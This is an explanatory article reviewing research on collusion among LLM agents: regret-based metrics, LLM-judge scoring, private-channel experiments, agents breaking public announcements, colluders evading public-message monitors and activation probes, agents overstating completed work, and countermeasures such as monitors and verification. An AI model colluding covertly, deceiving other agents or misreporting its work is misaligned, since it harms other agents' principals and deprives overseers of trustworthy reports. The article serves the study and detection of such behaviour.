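- Overall regret is the best possible team score minus the actual one.
- An agent's regret is the most it could have gained by changing only its own action, with everyone else's actions held fixed.
- Coalition regret is the average regret of the agents suspected of colluding.
- Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus coalition regret.

Unlike calibrated regret, an agent's regret here concerns a single decision. Take three agents, A, B and C, where A and B share a private channel. There are four tasks, and an agent that claims a task somebody else has claimed loses 10. Otherwise, the rewards are:

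| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| **C** | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The team does best if A takes task 2, B takes task 3 and C takes task 1, for a total of 22. These are the results of that division and three others:

| What happens | Tasks of A, B, C | Overall regret | Regret of A, B, C | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
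| Everyone follows the best plan | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A takes task 1 and talks C into task 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| A takes task 1, but C ignores the advice | 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Nobody colludes, but C misjudges its costs | 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 2, 0, 6 | 5 |

When A persuades C to take task 4, C misses the 5 available from task 2. C's regret is 2, while A and B have none, so the coalition advantage is 2. If C ignores the advice, A still earns 8 instead of 6 and C still earns 5 instead of 9, but the coalition advantage is 0. C's loss doesn't count because A had already taken task 1. The highest coalition advantage comes from C's honest mistake, because the measure captures which agents missed opportunities but not why.

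### Scoring the conversation

The other measure is the average of scores that a language model, GPT-5.4, gives each conversation. Nakamura and colleagues have it score three questions from 0 to 5: whether collusion occurred, whether agents tried to tamper with decisions made in other channels, and whether they planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. On the collusion question, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and a 5 means collusion was central to the discussion.

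Three people rated 36 of the conversations without knowing which experimental group each came from. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the median human rating was 0.67 for collusion, but only 0.37 for tampering and 0.42 for manipulation. The raters also agreed less with each other about tampering and manipulation. The model's agreement with the human consensus was not significantly worse than an individual rater's, but 36 conversations are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

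### Nineteen models get a private channel

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. They introduced it as neutrally as the public channel and didn't mention collusion. In another group, they also told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximize its joint reward. For each of 19 models, they compared both groups with teams that had only the public channel.

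| Change compared with teams without a private channel | No prompt to collude | Prompt to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 57.9% of models (11 of 19) | 78.9% (15 of 19) |
| Conversation score rose by at least 1 point | 10.5% (2 of 19) | 78.9% (15 of 19) |

The two measures can combine in four ways:

| | Suspicious conversation | Unsuspicious conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition gains an advantage** | Direct collusion: the agents make a plan and carry it out | Hidden collusion: the agents benefit, but their messages look harmless |
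| **Coalition gains no advantage** | Attempted collusion: the agents make a plan but don't carry it out, or it fails | No sign of collusion |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude from the percentages that agents collude more openly when prompted and more covertly when not. Even with a prompt, the models whose conversations became more suspicious were not the ones whose coalitions gained the most. The correlation between the two changes was −0.14 with a prompt and −0.24 without one, and neither was statistically significant.

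Agents built on Kimi K2 planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't help them, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". The researchers let the colluders choose first, in case they had failed only because other agents had already claimed the best tasks. The colluders still gained no significant advantage, although better choices were available.

More alarming messages didn't make collusion more effective. A simple instruction to maximize the coalition's reward raised the coalition's advantage more than instructions to deceive and manipulate did. When colluders claimed to be in charge of assigning tasks, they sometimes went for the same task, and in the worst case their regret rose to 2.65 times its usual level.

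### Could the result be due to chance?

If the private channel had no effect, each model's coalition advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall. At least 11 of 19 models would then show a rise about 32% of the time. With a prompt to collude, 15 of 19 models showed a rise, and at least that many would do so by chance only about 1% of the time.

The two percentages for agents without a prompt are also based on very different thresholds. Any rise in coalition advantage counts, but the conversation score has to rise by a full point on a five-point scale. The gap between 57.9% and 10.5% is therefore poor evidence of hidden collusion.

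The paper's appendix tests the average changes across all 19 models without a prompt to collude:

| Measure | Average change | 95% confidence interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation score | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 | 0.00002 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 | 0.25 |

This shows nearly the opposite. The private channel reliably changed what the agents wrote but had no detectable effect on how much the coalition gained. The appendix therefore describes unprompted collusion mainly as attempted collusion.

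Even "attempted" may be too strong. In the paper's example of an unprompted private message, an agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, as a good team member would. Writing style may also affect the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its score didn't change, while models with higher scores, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote more and were more willing to coordinate.

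The best evidence for unprompted collusion in actions comes from GPT-4.1 mini. Nakamura and colleagues extended their test of this model from 10 to 50 random seeds and found that its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). Its conversation score rose by only 0.13, so an auditor would probably have found nothing wrong in the messages. But they picked this model because its advantage had already risen a lot in the first test, and they call the result exploratory.

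### What else could explain an advantage?

A private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more opportunity to communicate. They might divide tasks better simply because they exchange more messages, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two effects. A fairer comparison would give the other teams an extra channel that everyone can read.

Agents' incompetence is less of a problem in the experiment than in practice, because agents make mistakes with and without a private channel, and comparing the two groups removes much of the effect of those mistakes. An auditor investigating a single incident has no second group to compare. Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove whether a language-model agent intended to coordinate or stumbled into a profitable outcome.

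The auditor also has to know whom to suspect. In the experiment, the researchers chose the two agents. A team of six has 15 possible pairs, and the coalition advantage averaged over all 15 is always zero. Unless every agent has the same regret, at least one pair will appear to have an advantage even if nobody colluded. Messages help here because a record of who wrote to whom can narrow the list of suspects before the auditor looks at their gains.

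Overall regret doesn't solve these problems, because a coalition can benefit without noticeably harming the team. In another environment, which simulates hospital departments that schedule patients and share supplies, Nakamura and colleagues told a coalition to favour itself discreetly. When the coalition included the agent that distributes supplies, overall regret stayed at its normal level, even though the coalition usually gained an advantage.

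All of these measures require the agents to share a goal and each agent's reward to be known. The manufacturer's three agents that prepare a demand forecast share a goal, but the manufacturer's and the supplier's purchasing agents don't. The experiments also involve a single decision by agents that nearly always run on the same model, so they can't show how collusion develops as agents learn.

### Can an auditor rely on what agents write?

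Agents often announce one action and take another, but this mismatch doesn't show whether they cooperated. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. One game was the diner's dilemma, in which agents split a restaurant bill equally and cooperate by ordering a cheap meal.

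| Model | Announcements broken | What the agents usually ordered | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | Cheap meals | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Expensive meals | 2.00 |

The Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, so they broke almost every announcement while cooperating almost perfectly. An auditor who counted only broken announcements would have judged both groups about equally untrustworthy.

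The private plans were more informative. In the groups that broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the broken announcements contradicted a plan the agent had already written. But in a game where one agent has to volunteer for a task that lowers its own payoff, the figure for GPT-5.2 was only 4.5%. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan is a model's output and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

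Behaviour could also change quickly. In the diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke all their announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second, so an audit of the first round alone would have been misleading.

Agents' words and actions matched better in a competitive card game. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret channel that they described as unfair to the other players. Ten of 12 models accepted it at least 98% of the time. In games with four small models, the allies coordinated against the others and gained a lasting lead in points. They may have succeeded where the Kimi K2 agents failed because they could help an ally simply by not challenging its bluffs.

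An auditor who can read only public messages may find no sign of collusion in them. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to push through the option that the evidence didn't support. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for this option in public before the vote. When limited to one false alarm per 100 honest discussions, the best monitor of the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts.

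Mohsin and Rahman also gave some agents the same instructions and a note saying that they had decided to refuse. A published detector that reads a model's internal activations could not distinguish these agents from the colluders. So in the prompted groups of Nakamura and colleagues, the instruction to join a secret coalition may itself make a conversation look suspicious, even if the agents never act on it.

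### How good are language models at spotting collusion?

The answer depends heavily on what the model knows in advance. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested language models on 20 conversations between agents that secretly counted cards using coded remarks, and 20 honest ones. Qwen3-32B never caught more than three of the 20 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better, but only with the right preparation:

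| What Claude Sonnet 5 received | Collusion caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
| A description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Only the training data that the paper's activation-based detectors used | 11 | 0 |

With general instructions, the model flagged every conversation, which is useless to an auditor. It was perfect only when given a description and examples of the behaviour to detect. An auditor may not have examples of the codes or tactics that agents develop as they keep learning.

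A narrower question may be easier to answer reliably than one that asks for a score from 0 to 5. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses a language model to check whether two agents agreed to approve each other's work regardless of its quality. One agent has to make a commitment or propose a rule and the other has to accept it in response, so an unanswered proposal or two unrelated statements don't count. A long, friendly discussion of who takes which task wouldn't count as collusion either.

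The auditor still has to check what the agents did afterwards. *Empty Commitments* (2026) lists studies in which agents overstated how much work they had completed or wrote reports that didn't match their action logs.

### Two ways to limit collusion

Nakamura and colleagues tested two countermeasures. One was a monitor, a language model that read the private messages and reported any coordination over tasks on the public channel. In 40 pairs of runs with agents prompted to collude, it reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The confidence interval for this reduction is wide, from 0.71 to 6.06.

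The monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whether or not it affects other agents. It would therefore flag much of the harmless coordination in the unprompted groups, and the researchers didn't report how often it raised false alarms. Such monitors may also become less effective. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so agents could work out a collusive plan without writing it down.

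The other countermeasure was to let agents verify claims. In a meeting-scheduling environment, colluders falsely claimed that a certain agent was unavailable all week. Without verification, the other agents believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases. When they could see a tamper-proof record of that agent's real availability, they never believed it, although the colluders sent about as many false messages as before.

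Verification doesn't require anyone to judge an agent's intentions, but it works only for claims that a trusted record can confirm. The manufacturer's agent could check whether the supplier has enough steel in stock if both companies share an inventory record. The supplier's agent couldn't check an inflated demand forecast this way, because the actual orders haven't been placed yet.
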